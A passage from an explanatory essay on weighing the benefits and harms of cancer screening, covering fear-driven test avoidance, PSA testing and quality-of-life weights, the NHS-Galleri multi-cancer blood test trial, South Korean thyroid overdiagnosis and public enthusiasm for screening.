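Dread could still outweigh the benefit of an ordinary screening test. The invented test for 10,000 people produced a net gain of 139 QALYs and found 80 cancers. The extra dread from knowing early would cancel that gain if each of those 80 people lost about 1.7 years of healthy life to it, which seems unlikely. But the gain would also disappear if everyone tested lost the equivalent of five healthy days to worrying about the appointment and the result. Most people probably don't worry that much, but a very anxious person might, and could reasonably decline the test.

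### How much fear keeps people from cancer tests

Offer and colleagues combined 92 studies and six American survey datasets, covering 564,497 people in 25 countries. They estimated that 30.3% of people avoided medical information or were likely to. The figure for cancer was 29.1% (interval 23.3% to 34.8%). It was lower for diabetes (24%) and higher for Huntington's (40%) and Alzheimer's (41%), as we would expect if people avoid bad news more when they can do nothing about it. However, the intervals overlap, and the one for Alzheimer's runs from 2% to 81%.

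These figures don't measure fear alone. Offer and colleagues counted people who refused a test, stayed away from doctors or failed to return for a result, as well as people who said they would rather not know, so the figures could include someone who missed a test because of a shift at work. The 40% for Huntington's is also far below the share of Oster's participants who went untested, perhaps because more people say they would take a test than actually take it.

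Fear seems to be only part of the reason people avoid information. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, avoidance had a correlation of 0.36 with perceived stigma, 0.26 with feeling overloaded with information, 0.20 with fatalism, 0.14 with anxiety and 0 with perceived threat. People avoided information less if they trusted the medical system, felt able to manage their health or had health insurance.

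Fear can also lead people to get screened. *Cancer worry frequency vs. intensity and self-reported colorectal cancer screening uptake* cites American data in which women who feared that a check would find bowel cancer were more likely to have had a camera examination of the bowel. In a Swedish survey, *Cancer Worry Distribution and Willingness to Undergo Colonoscopy*, people who worried more about cancer were more willing to have a colonoscopy. The Swedish researchers mention two possible reasons why studies disagree. Moderate worry may motivate people while severe worry deters them, or fear of cancer may encourage screening while fear of the procedure discourages it.

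A stool test done at home removes the procedure and most of the inconvenience. Clarke, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *The role of defensive information processing in population-based colorectal cancer screening uptake*, surveyed people in Dublin whom a screening programme had invited to take such a test. They measured seven defensive reactions, ways of thinking or behaving that protect a person from an upsetting possibility. The examples in the table are adapted from ACP's *Defensiveness may help explain limited uptake of FIT, Irish study finds* (2023), and the odds ratios come from Clarke's slides of the same title. A ratio below 1 means people who scored higher on that reaction were less likely to have done the test.

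| Reaction | Example | Odds ratio on its own | Odds ratio allowing for the other six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting the test off | Waiting until life is less busy | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Exempting oneself | Seeing no need because one's bowels are regular | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Rejecting the message | Believing that few people get bowel cancer | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| Avoiding information | Not watching programmes about cancer | 0.65 | 0.89 |
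| Avoiding doctors | Going only when something is serious | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Blunting | Trying not to think about bowel cancer | 0.74 | 1.17 |
| Playing down the risk | Believing that nobody can follow all health advice | 0.78 | 1.06 |

All seven reactions were stronger among people who had not done the test. After adjustment for the other reactions, only putting the test off and exempting oneself still clearly predicted not doing it, and neither is plainly a sign of fear. Someone waiting for a quieter month may be frightened or just busy, and someone who thinks regular bowels rule out cancer may be misinformed. Avoiding information and blunting come closest to a fear of knowing, but neither was a clear predictor after the same adjustment.

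The survey may have missed the most frightened people. Of those who had done the test, 53% replied, compared with 8% of those who had not. A person who can't bear to think about cancer is unlikely to fill in a questionnaire about it. People also answered after they had decided whether to take the test, so some of their answers may be excuses.

Clarke, Kearney and colleagues (2021), in *Negative emotions and cancer fatalism are independently associated with uptake*, used the same survey and found much lower uptake (odds ratio 0.16) among people who agreed both that the test was disgusting and that taking it was tempting fate. Fear of tempting fate sounds like fear of the result, but disgust is a reaction to the test itself, and the odds ratio combines the two.

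Fatalism is the belief that cancer will kill people whatever they do. England is a useful place to study it because the bowel test and any treatment are free. Even so, *Social Cognitive Mediators of Sociodemographic Differences in Colorectal Cancer Screening Uptake* reports that 35% of people in the poorest fifth of areas took up their first invitation, compared with 61% in the richest.

The psychologist Anne Miles and colleagues looked for reasons other than cost why people do or don't get screened, in a study of 529 English adults aged 60 to 69, according to the cancer education charity ecancer. People who were less fatalistic and rated their health as better were more likely to do the test. HealthDay's *Lower Cancer Fatalism Tied to Increased Cancer Screening* reports that differences in fatalism and self-rated health helped explain why uptake varied with social position.

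The English kit was free, but using it still took effort because it required three stool samples. Fatalism is also more a belief about treatment than a fear. To a fatalist, cancer resembles Huntington's disease, because if nothing can be done, a test brings only dread. A fatalist who declines may be reasoning well from a false belief, and evidence that treatment works could change their mind. Poor health is different because it can reduce the years of life a person stands to gain from screening.

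The evidence on fatalism is also inconsistent. *The role of sex and rurality in cancer fatalistic beliefs* notes that most earlier studies found no significant relationship between fatalism and bowel screening once they adjusted for other differences. According to OncLive's *Lower Rate of Colorectal Cancer Screening*, Miles and colleagues themselves point out that researchers have measured fatalism in different ways.

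Asking people why they avoid a test doesn't separate fear from inconvenience either, because many people give both reasons. In *Colorectal cancer screening challenges in southwestern Saudi Arabia*, 42% of respondents agreed that fear of the result was a barrier to the stool test, 30% named lack of time, and 51% did not know the test was available.

Paying people to collect the results of a test they have already taken comes closer to isolating fear. In a study in Malawi that Oster and colleagues describe, Rebecca Thornton offered people money to collect their HIV test results, and 20% still did not. Fear probably explains many of those refusals, although some people may have found the payment too small to justify the trip. HIV also carries a stigma that bowel cancer mostly does not.

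## PSA testing and the price put on side effects

A man can be willing to learn that he has prostate cancer and still refuse a PSA test because of what treatment might do to him. Surgery and radiotherapy can cure the disease, but they leave many men impotent and some incontinent. Two men with the same risk of cancer can use the same medical facts in an expected-value calculation and get opposite answers because one minds those side effects more than the other.

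### What 23 years of follow-up found

The European Randomized Study of Screening for Prostate Cancer (ERSPC) began in 1993. Researchers in eight countries randomly assigned 162,236 men aged 55 to 69 to be offered a PSA test repeatedly, usually every four years, or not at all. Of the men screened, 28% had at least one positive result, but only 24% of the biopsies found cancer, according to The ASCO Post's *Extended ERSPC Analysis Demonstrates Long-Term Mortality Benefit of PSA Screening*.

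*European Study of Prostate Cancer Screening* (Roobol, de Vos and colleagues, 2025) reported the results after a median follow-up of 23 years. Deaths from prostate cancer were 13% lower in the group invited to screening (confidence interval 5% to 20%). The absolute difference was 0.22 percentage points, or one death prevented for every 456 men invited. The invited group also had 30% more prostate cancer diagnoses, which is 27 extra per 1,000 men, or 12 for each death prevented. Roobol estimates that about half of the extra diagnoses were overdiagnosis (Urology Times, *ERSPC 23-year data reinforce need for risk-based PSA screening*, 2025).

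The balance looked worse earlier in the trial. The 13-year and 16-year figures in the table come from *A 16-year Follow-up of the European Randomized study of Screening* (Hugosson, Roobol and colleagues, 2019).

| Follow-up | Relative fall in prostate cancer deaths | Absolute fall, percentage points | Men invited per death prevented | Extra diagnoses per death prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 years | 21% | 0.14 | 742 | 26 |
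| 16 years | 20% | 0.18 | 570 | 18 |
| 23 years | 13% | 0.22 | 456 | 12 |

The first report, in 2009, gave 1,410 invitations and 48 extra diagnoses per death prevented, as Roobol recalls in UroToday's *ERSPC 23-Year Update* (2025). The earlier figures depend somewhat on the method of calculation. Roobol and colleagues now calculate 628 invitations at 16 years instead of 570, but the trend is the same either way.

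Longer follow-up changes the result because screening produces diagnoses at once and prevents deaths much later. When a PSA test finds a tumour years before it would cause symptoms, it initially adds to the number of diagnoses. Over time, men in the uninvited group develop symptoms and get the same diagnosis, so part of the surplus disappears, while the prevented deaths begin to show. Scheerders reports in *Screening reduces prostate cancer mortality, even after more than twenty years* that just over half of the men have died so far, so the figures may change again.

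The relative reduction shrank, probably because the screening ended. The men received their last invitations between the ages of 67 and 78, depending on the country. Anssi Auvinen, one of the investigators, says in Clinical Lab Products' *PSA screening shows sustained mortality reduction* that the effect starts to fade once screening stops and largely disappears within nine years.

These are the effects of inviting men to screening, whether or not they attended. For men who attended at least once, Hugosson and colleagues estimated a 25% reduction in prostate cancer mortality at 16 years. A single test seems to do very little. In CAP, a British trial that invited men to one PSA test, the invited group's risk of dying of prostate cancer was 0.09 percentage points lower after 15 years, according to the UK National Screening Committee's *Prostate Cancer Screening Economic Model* (2026).

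### How side effects enter the calculation

In *Quality-of-life effects of prostate-specific antigen screening*, Heijnsdijk, Wever and colleagues (2012) used the first 11 years of ERSPC data to simulate a yearly PSA test from age 55 to 69. For every 1,000 men followed until death, the model predicted nine fewer deaths from prostate cancer and 73 life-years gained, an average of 27 days per man, or 8.4 years per death avoided.

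As in the German mammography model, each state of health has a quality weight. The deduction for a side effect is the weight lost, multiplied by the number of years it lasts and the number of men who have it. The Incidental Economist's *Quality of life and the PSA test* quotes the rates used in the model, from studies in Rotterdam and Sweden. Incontinence affected 1% to 2% of the men before surgery and 6% to 16% afterwards. Among men who had been potent before treatment, 83% to 88% were impotent after surgery and 42% to 66% after radiotherapy.

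Screening also makes these problems last longer. The researchers estimated that it finds tumours 5 to 12 years before symptoms appear, so a man who would have had surgery at 70 might have it at 62 and live with the consequences for eight more years. Overdiagnosed men, who would never have needed surgery, account for a large part of the deduction.

But the model also predicted that 14 fewer men per 1,000 would need palliative treatment for advanced cancer. After all these adjustments, the gain was 56 QALYs per 1,000 men, or 20 days each. When Heijnsdijk and colleagues varied the quality weights, the result ranged from a loss of 21 QALYs (eight days per man) to a gain of 97 (35 days per man).

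The gain in QALYs can exceed the 73 life-years because avoiding advanced cancer improves years that a man would have lived anyway. If he hardly minds impotence but would find advanced cancer terrible, that improvement outweighs the deductions.

The range extends much further above zero than below it, but this does not mean that most men would gain, as Harold Sox warned in an editorial quoted by The Incidental Economist. The range shows what happens under different values, and nobody knew how many men held each set of values.

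### Where the quality weights come from

In a time trade-off, a researcher asks someone to imagine living ten more years with a condition, then asks for the fewest years of full health they would accept instead. If a man would accept nine and a half years in place of ten with impotence, impotence has a weight of 0.95 for him. In a standard gamble, the researcher offers an imaginary cure that either works or kills the patient at once. If the man would accept a 5% risk of death but no more, the weight is again 0.95. Researchers can also give patients a questionnaire such as the EQ-5D, which covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and mood, and convert the answers into a weight with a standard formula.

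These methods can give different results for the same man. If he hates gambling with his life, he will accept very little risk of death even to escape a condition that makes him miserable, so the standard gamble will understate how bad he finds the condition.

Few modelers measure the quality-of-life weights themselves. *Systematic Review of Cost-Effectiveness Models in Prostate Cancer* found nine studies that took all their weights from Heijnsdijk and colleagues, who had collected them from a registry and various other papers. None of the studies in the review justified its choice of weights in the recommended detail. Agreement between prostate models is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if each model used independently measured weights.

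A man can use the time trade-off to do the calculation with his own values. Suppose that each death prevented adds 8.4 years of life, as in the 2012 model, and involves 12 extra diagnoses, as in ERSPC after 23 years. For simplicity, suppose all 12 men are treated and live with side effects for ten years. Each man's loss is then the number of years of life he would give up to avoid those side effects.

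| Time a man would give up to avoid ten years of side effects | QALYs lost by 12 patients | Net QALYs per death prevented | Days per man invited |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +8.4 | +7 |
| 6 months | 6 | +2.4 | +2 |
| 1 year | 12 | −3.6 | −3 |
| 2 years | 24 | −15.6 | −12 |

The break-even point is about eight months. With the 48 extra diagnoses in the 2009 report, it would have been about two months, so the longer follow-up alone would change the answer for many men. The example exaggerates the harm by assuming that every extra patient has lasting side effects, and it leaves out the benefit of avoiding advanced cancer. A man who attends screening regularly can also expect a larger gain than the average man invited.

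### Imagining a condition and living with it

The weights also depend on whom researchers ask. *Evaluating the Clinical Impact of a Genomic Classifier in Prostate Cancer* used healthy men's average answers to time trade-off questions. Patients' own answers can be very different. *The cost-effectiveness of active surveillance compared to watchful waiting and radical prostatectomy* takes its weights from a study by Korfage and colleagues, in which men scored 0.89 before prostate surgery and 0.90 after it, so on those figures the operation did not reduce their quality of life.

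This is partly because people adapt. A man with a weak bladder learns where the toilets are, and couples find other ways to be close. Someone imagining the condition tends to think about the loss and forget that most of the day would go on as before. Patients may also lower their standard for a good day, or feel so relieved that the cancer was removed that they mind the side effects less.

The EQ-5D questionnaire probably explains some of it too. It has no question about sex or bladder control, so a man could become impotent without changing any of his answers.

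Patients' ratings are the better guide to how a man will feel five years after surgery. The healthy man's rating isn't necessarily mistaken, because he may value his sex life in itself, even if he would eventually stop missing it. But if he refuses because he expects to be wretched for the rest of his life, talking to a few men who have had the operation could change his mind.

A Finnish trial, part of ERSPC, compared quality of life after ten years among men with prostate cancer in the invited and uninvited groups. *The Benefits and Harms of Screening for Prostate Cancer* reports differences ranging from 2 points in favour of the uninvited group to 6 points in favour of the invited group, on scales of 0 to 100. This is weak evidence that screening is harmless, because the invited group's patients included overdiagnosed men. Their counterparts in the uninvited group were never diagnosed,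 so they were not in the comparison.

### What surveillance and MRI have changed

Many men with low-risk cancer now choose active surveillance, which means regular tests and no treatment unless the cancer progresses. *From Screening to Mortality Reduction* (Hogenhout, Remmers and colleagues, 2023) found that surgery and radiotherapy became less common over the course of the Rotterdam trial, while surveillance became more common. If six of the 12 extra patients in the example choose surveillance, and each loses 0.2 QALY over ten years to worry and repeated tests, the break-even point rises from eight months to about 14 months.

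Surveillance has its own harms. The UK National Screening Committee's *Screening for prostate cancer* (2026) mentions anxiety and the risk that men will switch to treatment they don't need. Treatment also still has serious side effects. The committee reports that six months after surgery, 66% of men have moderate or severe erectile problems and 19% have moderate to severe incontinence, compared with 48% and 6% after radiotherapy.

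Doctors in many places now order a prostate MRI after a raised PSA result. This spares some men a biopsy, which matters because about 72% of men with a raised PSA have no cancer. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to 23 year follow up data*, the cancer researcher Nick James says that MRI can greatly reduce overdiagnosis and overtreatment. The surgeon Derek Rosario replies, in effect, that no trial has yet shown that screening with MRI prevents as many deaths. A scan that misses harmless tumours could also miss some dangerous ones. TRANSFORM, a large British trial that began in November 2025, is comparing modern ways of screening.

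The committee's own model includes MRI and surveillance, and its predictions closely matched ERSPC's 23-year results. The committee still concluded that screening all men would do more harm than good. It estimated that half of the cancers found by screening at age 60 would be overdiagnosed. In 2026 it recommended screening only for men aged 45 to 61 who have both a harmful change in the BRCA2 gene and a family history of certain cancers, and the government accepted this, according to Cancer Research UK's *UK NSC recommends targeted prostate cancer screening* (2026).

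Newer models that use genetic risk scores to decide whom to test still don't show clearly whether testing does more good than harm. *Projected clinical utility of polygenic risk score-stratified cancer screening* reports results ranging from a loss of 20,000 QALYs to a gain of 36,000 per 100,000 men, depending on the assumptions.

### When two men can both be right

A national committee has to choose one set of weights for everyone, but a man deciding for himself can use his own. In the simplified example, someone who would give up six months of life to avoid ten years of side effects should take the test, and someone who would give up a year should refuse it. An observer who saw only their choices might conclude that one of them had ignored the expected benefit, even though both had calculated it correctly.

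This defence works only if men's choices follow their values, and testing among older men gives reason to doubt that they do. In its 2018 statement, *Screening for Prostate Cancer*, the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended against PSA screening from age 70. Heijnsdijk and colleagues had found that continuing the yearly tests from age 69 to 74 added nine life-years per 1,000 men but no QALYs, because the extra harms cancelled the whole gain.

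*Low-Value Prostate-Specific Antigen Screening in Older Males* (Kalavacherla, Riviere and colleagues, 2023) used a 2020 survey of 32,306 American men aged 70 or over who had never had prostate cancer. In the previous two years, 55% of men aged 70 to 74 had taken a PSA test, as had 52% of those aged 75 to 79 and 39% of those aged 80 and over. A few of the youngest may have had their most recent test at 68 or 69, when guidelines still left the decision to the individual.

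Some of these men may have had good reasons to be tested. A gain of zero QALYs is an average, and a healthy man of 72 who is already impotent has less to lose than most. But if men were weighing the side effects, those who had heard about them should have been less likely to take the test. In the survey, men who remembered a doctor explaining the advantages had nine times the odds of having been tested recently, while hearing about the disadvantages made no difference. The ninefold figure probably overstates how much the explanation persuaded men, because doctors tend to explain the advantages to men they already plan to test.

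England shows a similar pattern, although guidance there sets no upper age. Collins, Oke and colleagues (2025), in *Prostate specific antigen retesting intervals and trends in England*, examined the records of 10 million men and found that those in their seventies had PSA tests at three times the rate of those in their fifties. The typical gap between tests was about a year, compared with four years in most of ERSPC. Most of these tests didn't follow symptoms. Older men have reason to worry, since 76% of British deaths from prostate cancer occur at 75 or later, but preventing such a death usually means finding the cancer many years earlier.

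Knowing the evidence doesn't guarantee a consistent choice either. A doctor writing in Sensible Medicine's *The PSA Screening Test and Humility* had refused the test, but then took it "in a recent moment of weakness". He thinks ERSPC's 23-year results support his earlier refusal, because about 499 in 500 invited men gain nothing and total deaths were the same in both groups. The second point is weak, because ERSPC, like NordICC, was too small to detect a change that small in total deaths. He also expects a positive result would bring worry and further tests.

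He may have been half joking, but by his own standards this was a mistake. People who intend to have a colonoscopy and never go make the opposite mistake. Present bias could explain both. It makes a colonoscopy look worse but a PSA test look better, because the PSA test takes a few minutes and a normal result brings relief within days, while a biopsy, surgery and impotence would come later. The wish to do something rather than nothing may have added to the temptation.

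His original refusal, like Prasad's refusal of a free MRI, was consistent with Good's theorem, because he did not count on a sensible response to the result. He writes that it is hard not to act once a PSA result is positive. A man who trusted himself to decline a needless biopsy, or to stay on surveillance when others urged surgery, would have much less reason to avoid the test.

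## A blood test for many cancers, tried on 142,000 people

Galleri, a blood test made by the Californian company GRAIL, looks for signs of more than 50 cancers, whereas a PSA test looks for signs of only one. Early models predicted that taking Galleri every year could cut late diagnoses by as much as half. In September 2026, researchers published the full results of the first randomised trial of such a test, so those predictions can now be checked.

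Dying cells, including those in tumours, release short fragments of DNA into the blood. DNA carries chemical tags, called methyl groups, that help to switch genes on and off. The pattern of tags differs between tissues and changes in cancer. A laboratory extracts the fragments from a blood sample and reads their tags, and software looks for patterns typical of cancer. If it finds one, the result is positive and lists one or two parts of the body where the tumour probably is. Doctors then look for the tumour there.

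### From a blood sample to a longer life

A positive result lengthens someone's life only if they have cancer, the test finds it at an earlier stage than doctors otherwise would, and earlier treatment works better. The average gain is a product:

*days gained per test = chance of finding a cancer × share found at an earlier stage × share of those who live longer as a result × days each of them gains*

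In the trial, Galleri found a cancer in 0.48% of tests. If it finds half of those cancers at an earlier stage, and half of those patients live 8 years longer, the average gain is 3.5 days of life per test. If it finds only a tenth of them at an earlier stage, the gain is 0.7 days, even though the test finds the same number of cancers.

Epocrates' *Multi-cancer early detection test improves patient outcomes* describes a model that estimated the later steps. For fast-growing tumours, it predicted that a yearly test would reduce late-stage diagnoses by 49% and deaths within five years by 21%. The model relied on a study that compared people already diagnosed with cancer to people without it. Such studies can overstate how well a test works, because diagnosed tumours tend to be larger than undiagnosed ones and to release more DNA.

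The trial's planners were more cautious and expected about 20% fewer late-stage cancers, according to *Impact of Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test on Late-Stage Cancer Diagnosis* (Sasieni, Johnson and colleagues, 2026).

### What the test found and missed

The trial, NHS-Galleri, enrolled 142,250 people aged 50 to 77 in England. All gave blood and were asked to return for two more yearly samples, and 88% came to the third appointment. The laboratory tested the blood of a randomly chosen half and stored the rest. Only people with a positive result learned which group they were in, so the others had no reason to change their behaviour. GRAIL paid for the trial and shared responsibility for its design and analysis.

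Neal, Dolly and colleagues (2026) reported the test's accuracy in *Performance of a multi-cancer early detection test*. They counted a cancer as missed if doctors diagnosed it within 12 months of a clear result.

| | First year | Second year | Third year | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive results | 1.03% | 0.80% | 0.90% | 0.91% |
| Share of cancers the test found | 37.2% | 27.1% | 26.7% | 30.7% |
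| False positives among people without cancer | 0.44% | 0.40% | 0.50% | 0.45% |
| Positive results that were right | 58.0% | 50.4% | 45.8% | 52.0% |

If 200 people take the test, two get a positive result and one of those two has cancer, according to NHS-Galleri's *How accurate was the test?* The invented test in the first section found 80% of cancers, but only 14% of its positive results were right. Galleri finds far fewer cancers, but its positive results are much more reliable because it gives less than a tenth as many false alarms. Some of its apparent false alarms may have been correct, since 54 of the 303 people with a false positive in the first year were diagnosed with cancer in the next two years, usually in a part of the body that the test had named.

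A clear result means much less than a positive one. About 1 in 65 people in the tested group were diagnosed with cancer within a year of giving blood, and so were 1 in 92 of those with a clear result. The test found 56 breast cancers and missed 301, so a clear result is not a good reason to skip a mammogram. It found 103 prostate cancers and missed 713, though missing some of them may be an advantage, since many prostate cancers would never cause trouble.

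The test is also worse at finding early cancers, which are the most important ones to find. Of the cancers it found, 39% were at stage I or II, compared with 67% of those it missed.

### Fewer stage IV cancers, but no fewer late ones

A stage I or II cancer is usually still confined to where it began. By stage III it has typically reached nearby tissue or lymph nodes, and by stage IV it has spread to distant organs. The trial's main aim was to reduce the number of people diagnosed at stage III or IV with any of 12 cancers, including lung, bowel and pancreatic cancer. Together, these 12 cause more than 60% of cancer deaths.

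This is a stricter measure than the share of cancers found early, because a test that found hundreds of harmless stage I tumours would raise that share even if it prevented no late-stage cancers.

| Stage at diagnosis, 12 cancers | Tested | Not tested | Ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I or II | 647 | 559 | 1.16 | 1.03 to 1.30 |
| III | 360 | 287 | 1.25 | |
| IV | 342 | 397 | 0.86 | 0.74 to 1.00 |
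| III or IV | 706 | 688 | 1.03 | 0.92 to 1.14 |

(The last row differs slightly from the sum of the two above it because the researchers counted some people differently.)

The trial missed its main aim. Stage IV cancers fell, but stage III cancers rose by more. Chance alone probably doesn't explain why the result fell short of the planners' forecast, because even the favourable end of the interval is a reduction of only 8%. Sasieni and colleagues say their simplified assumptions about how tumours grow and when they become detectable led them to predict a larger and faster change than they saw.

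They also see reasons for hope. In the first year, the test found many cancers that had built up unnoticed, and the tested group had 19% more late-stage diagnoses than the other group. In the third year, the tested group had 12% fewer, and 26% fewer at stage IV. Diagnoses after an emergency hospital visit fell from 286 to 225 over the whole trial. Charles Swanton, who led the study, called it "a landmark achievement" in The ASCO Post's *Annual Galleri Screening Reduced Stage IV Cancer Diagnoses but Missed Primary Endpoint*.

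The trend in late-stage cancers is weaker evidence than it looks. If the test finds a stage III cancer in the first year that would otherwise have been found at stage III in the second, the first year's count rises and the second year's falls, but the total stays the same. The fall in stage IV cancers is harder to explain this way, because the tested group did not have more of them in the first year. But its confidence interval just reaches no effect, and the researchers had planned not to run formal statistical tests on secondary results if the main one failed.

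An editorial published with the results gave "an unambiguous 'no'" on whether the test was ready for population-wide screening (quoted in Levin-Scherz, 2026, *Grail multicancer early detection test*). Levin-Scherz, a physician who advises employers on health coverage, agrees that there is no good evidence of benefit yet, but expects later versions to be used in medical care.

### What the trial cannot yet say about deaths

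Nobody knows whether the test lengthens lives. Finding a cancer at stage III instead of stage IV helps if treatment can still cure the patient. But if the cancer has already spread in deposits too small to show on a scan, the earlier diagnosis may not delay the patient's death.

The extra diagnoses are also hard to interpret. The test found 937 cancers, but the tested group had only 237 more cancers than the other group, so roughly 700 of the 937 would have been diagnosed during the trial anyway. The other 237 are a mix of cancers that will appear later in the untested group and cancers that would never have appeared. Sasieni and colleagues think most would have appeared later. They cite earlier studies in which cancer patients with a positive result survived about as long as cancer patients in general, even when the cancer was early-stage. If many of the tumours had been harmless, those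 patients should have lived longer. Longer follow-up should settle this, as it partly did for PSA testing.

The researchers plan to compare cancer deaths three and six years after the last appointments, around 2027 and 2030, but the trial is too small to detect a modest difference. Analyzing the stored blood from the untested group could help by showing who in that group would have tested positive. Researchers could then compare deaths among those people with deaths among people who did test positive, leaving out the great majority of participants, whom the test could hardly have helped.

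Until then, the stage IV result allows a rough estimate of the benefit. There were 55 fewer stage IV cancers after about 197,000 tests, or one fewer for every 3,600 tests. Americans typically pay $700 or more per test, so avoiding one stage IV cancer costs about $2.5 million. If avoiding one adds five years of life (an invented figure), the three tests together add an average of 1.4 days per person, or 17 good hours, at about $500,000 per life-year. Across the confidence interval, the gain ranges from nothing to 2.6 days.

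This leaves out any benefit from finding more cancers at stages I and II, and any harm from overdiagnosis or unnecessary tests. The known harms are small. Fewer than 1% of participants had side effects from taking part, none serious, although the trial did not systematically record what happened to people during hospital tests. Three short appointments could still be worth the time for someone who can ignore the price.

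### Where the American regulator stands

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has not approved Galleri, but Americans can buy it because the government allows limited use of certain laboratory tests without approval. On 23 September 2026, a panel of outside advisers voted 10 to 0 that the test is safe, 6 to 4 that it is effective, and 7 to 2, with one abstention, that its benefits outweigh its risks, according to GRAIL's *FDA Panel Backs Galleri Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test* (2026). The FDA does not have to follow the panel's advice. GRAIL expects approval in the first part of 2027, MedTech Dive reports.

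The panel considered a different question from the one the trial tested. GRAIL's application included only the first year of the English data, which show how many cancers the test finds but not whether three years of testing reduce late-stage diagnoses. The FDA's review did not mention that the trial had missed its main aim, according to ABC News' *Grail's cancer blood test faces high-stakes FDA review* (2026). FDA staff asked the panel whether the test finds enough early cancers for GRAIL to market it as "early detection". GRAIL has also changed the test since the studies and used frozen blood samples from them to evaluate the new version.

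Approval could lead Medicare and private insurers to pay for the test, which would make it cheaper for patients but would not show that it lengthens their lives. *Grail multicancer detection test wins FDA advisers' backing* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the FDA's advisers also said the test should not replace recommended screening.

### Thyroid cancer in South Korea

South Korea's experience with thyroid screening shows what can happen when a country expands testing before anyone knows whether it saves lives. In 1999 the government began a national screening programme for several cancers. The programme did not include thyroid cancer, but clinics offered a neck ultrasound as a cheap extra, and many people accepted.

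Critics of whole-body MRI cite a 15-fold rise in thyroid cancer diagnoses in South Korea between 1993 and 2011, reported in a 2014 article by Ahn, Kim and Welch in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Doctors diagnosed more than 40,000 people in 2011, while 300 to 400 a year died of the disease, about as many as before thyroid scans became popular. Nearly all the patients had surgery. About two thirds lost the whole thyroid and must take hormone pills for life. About 11% developed a lasting shortage of the hormone that controls calcium, and 2% had a paralysed vocal cord.

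The scans found real cancers while they were small. But many people have tiny thyroid tumours that never grow, so removing them prevented few deaths, if any. Comparing the predicted number of lives saved with the number of deaths from the disease would have exposed an overoptimistic calculation. If screening had saved just one in 50 of those 40,000 patients, it would have prevented 800 deaths a year, at least twice as many as the disease caused.

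In 2014 a group of Korean doctors publicly advised healthy people against the scans, and newspapers and television covered the dispute. Thyroid operations fell by about a third within a year. The disease could not have become that much rarer so quickly, so the fall is further evidence that the scans had caused the epidemic. It also shows that people can give up a popular test when doctors explain its harms, although some of the fall may have come from doctors who stopped offering the test.

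### Patients who already have symptoms

Another English trial, STRIDE-RCT, will use blood tests for several cancers in people who have seen a doctor about symptoms. The Department of Health and Social Care's *New NHS blood test trial to help spot cancers earlier* (2026) says the trial will include more than 20,000 patients aged 45 and over with abdominal symptoms such as persistent bloating. A positive result will help the doctor decide whether to refer the patient urgently. Only 2% to 6% of urgent cancer referrals currently lead to a diagnosis.

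These patients have symptoms, so testing them is not strictly screening, and their higher base rate of cancer changes the calculation. The table applies Galleri's accuracy to two groups of 10,000 people, one with the base rate in NHS-Galleri and one with a base rate of 4%. The figures are only an illustration, because STRIDE-RCT uses other tests.

| | No symptoms | Symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| People with cancer | 155 | 400 |
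| Cancers found | 48 | 123 |
| False alarms | 44 | 43 |
| Positive results that are right | 52% | 74% |
| People with a clear result who have cancer | 1.1% | 2.8% |

The same number of tests finds two and a half times as many cancers with no more false alarms. The real advantage could be larger, because tumours that cause symptoms tend to release more DNA. But a clear result becomes more dangerous. English guidelines generally advise an urgent referral when the risk of cancer reaches about 3%, and a patient's risk after a clear result would still be close to that. If the doctor took the clear result as a reason to wait, the test could delay a diagnosis.

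Overdiagnosis should be less common than in screening, since many of the tumours will be causing the symptoms. Prostate cancer, one of the cancers the trial covers, could be an exception, because a man who sees his doctor about bloating could learn of a harmless, unrelated prostate tumour.

Finding each cancer may also bring less benefit, because symptoms would often have led to a diagnosis within months anyway. According to the government's announcement, about nine in ten people with stage 1 bowel cancer survive five years, compared with one in ten at stage 4. Because of lead-time and length bias, that comparison does not show how much a patient would gain from an earlier diagnosis. Even if the tests don't help anyone live longer, they could still be useful by sparing people needless referrals.

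### How much of an untested benefit to count

Thyroid screening failed at the last step of the calculation because earlier treatment did not reduce deaths. Galleri found cancers but did not reduce late-stage diagnoses over three years, and its effect on deaths is unknown. Whole-body MRI also finds cancers, but Alexander had to guess how many patients benefit.

Forecasts for other tests give some idea of how far to discount such guesses. In the NordICC colonoscopy trial, bowel cancer deaths have so far fallen about half as much as the planners expected, and even that fall may be due to chance. For Galleri, the most favourable result consistent with the trial is less than half of what the planners forecast. These tests are not a random sample, and CT scans of smokers' lungs did reduce lung cancer deaths by a fifth.

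When a test has good detection figures but no trial, it is reasonable to start by counting a quarter of the predicted benefit, then check whether counting none or half of it would change the decision. The quarter is a judgement, and a trial of a similar test for the same cancer would justify a higher figure. Only the benefit should be discounted, because the price, the appointments and the false alarms are already known. A quarter of Alexander's eight beneficiaries per 1,000 scans is two, barely above the 1.7 at which a free scan breaks even.

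## Wanting a test that does not save lives

Giving an unproven benefit less weight will sway people who want a test to help them live longer. But many people say they would take a cancer test that could not lengthen their lives. If they mean it, a calculation that counts only life-years, side effects and time leaves out something they want.

### Surveys of demand for testing

In *Enthusiasm for cancer screening in the United States*, Schwartz, Woloshin and colleagues (2004) telephoned 500 Americans who had never had cancer and gave them a hypothetical choice between $1,000 in cash and a free full-body CT scan. The scan was preferred by 73%. At $100,000 per QALY, $1,000 is equivalent to nearly four days of healthy life, so these people valued the scan at least that much, although no trial had shown that it did any good. Some might have chosen differently if the money had been real.

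The researchers also asked about tests with no obvious medical use. Two thirds of the Americans wanted a test for a cancer that nobody could treat, and 56% wanted one for a cancer that grows too slowly to cause trouble.

Waller, Osborne and Wardle (2014), in *Enthusiasm for cancer screening in Great Britain*, put the same questions to 2,024 people aged 50 to 80. The researchers expected less enthusiasm than in the United States, because companies in Britain rarely advertise tests to the public and the health service sends out information about the risks. Yet 89% of the British respondents thought routine screening was almost always a good idea, compared with 87% of the Americans, so advertising is unlikely to be the main source of people's faith in screening. Dannhauser, Usher-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving attitudes towards cancer screening*, repeated the survey online in 2024.

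| Survey | Ages | Want a test for an untreatable cancer | Want a test for a harmless, slow-growing cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2001–02 | Women 40+, men 50+ | about 67% | 56% |
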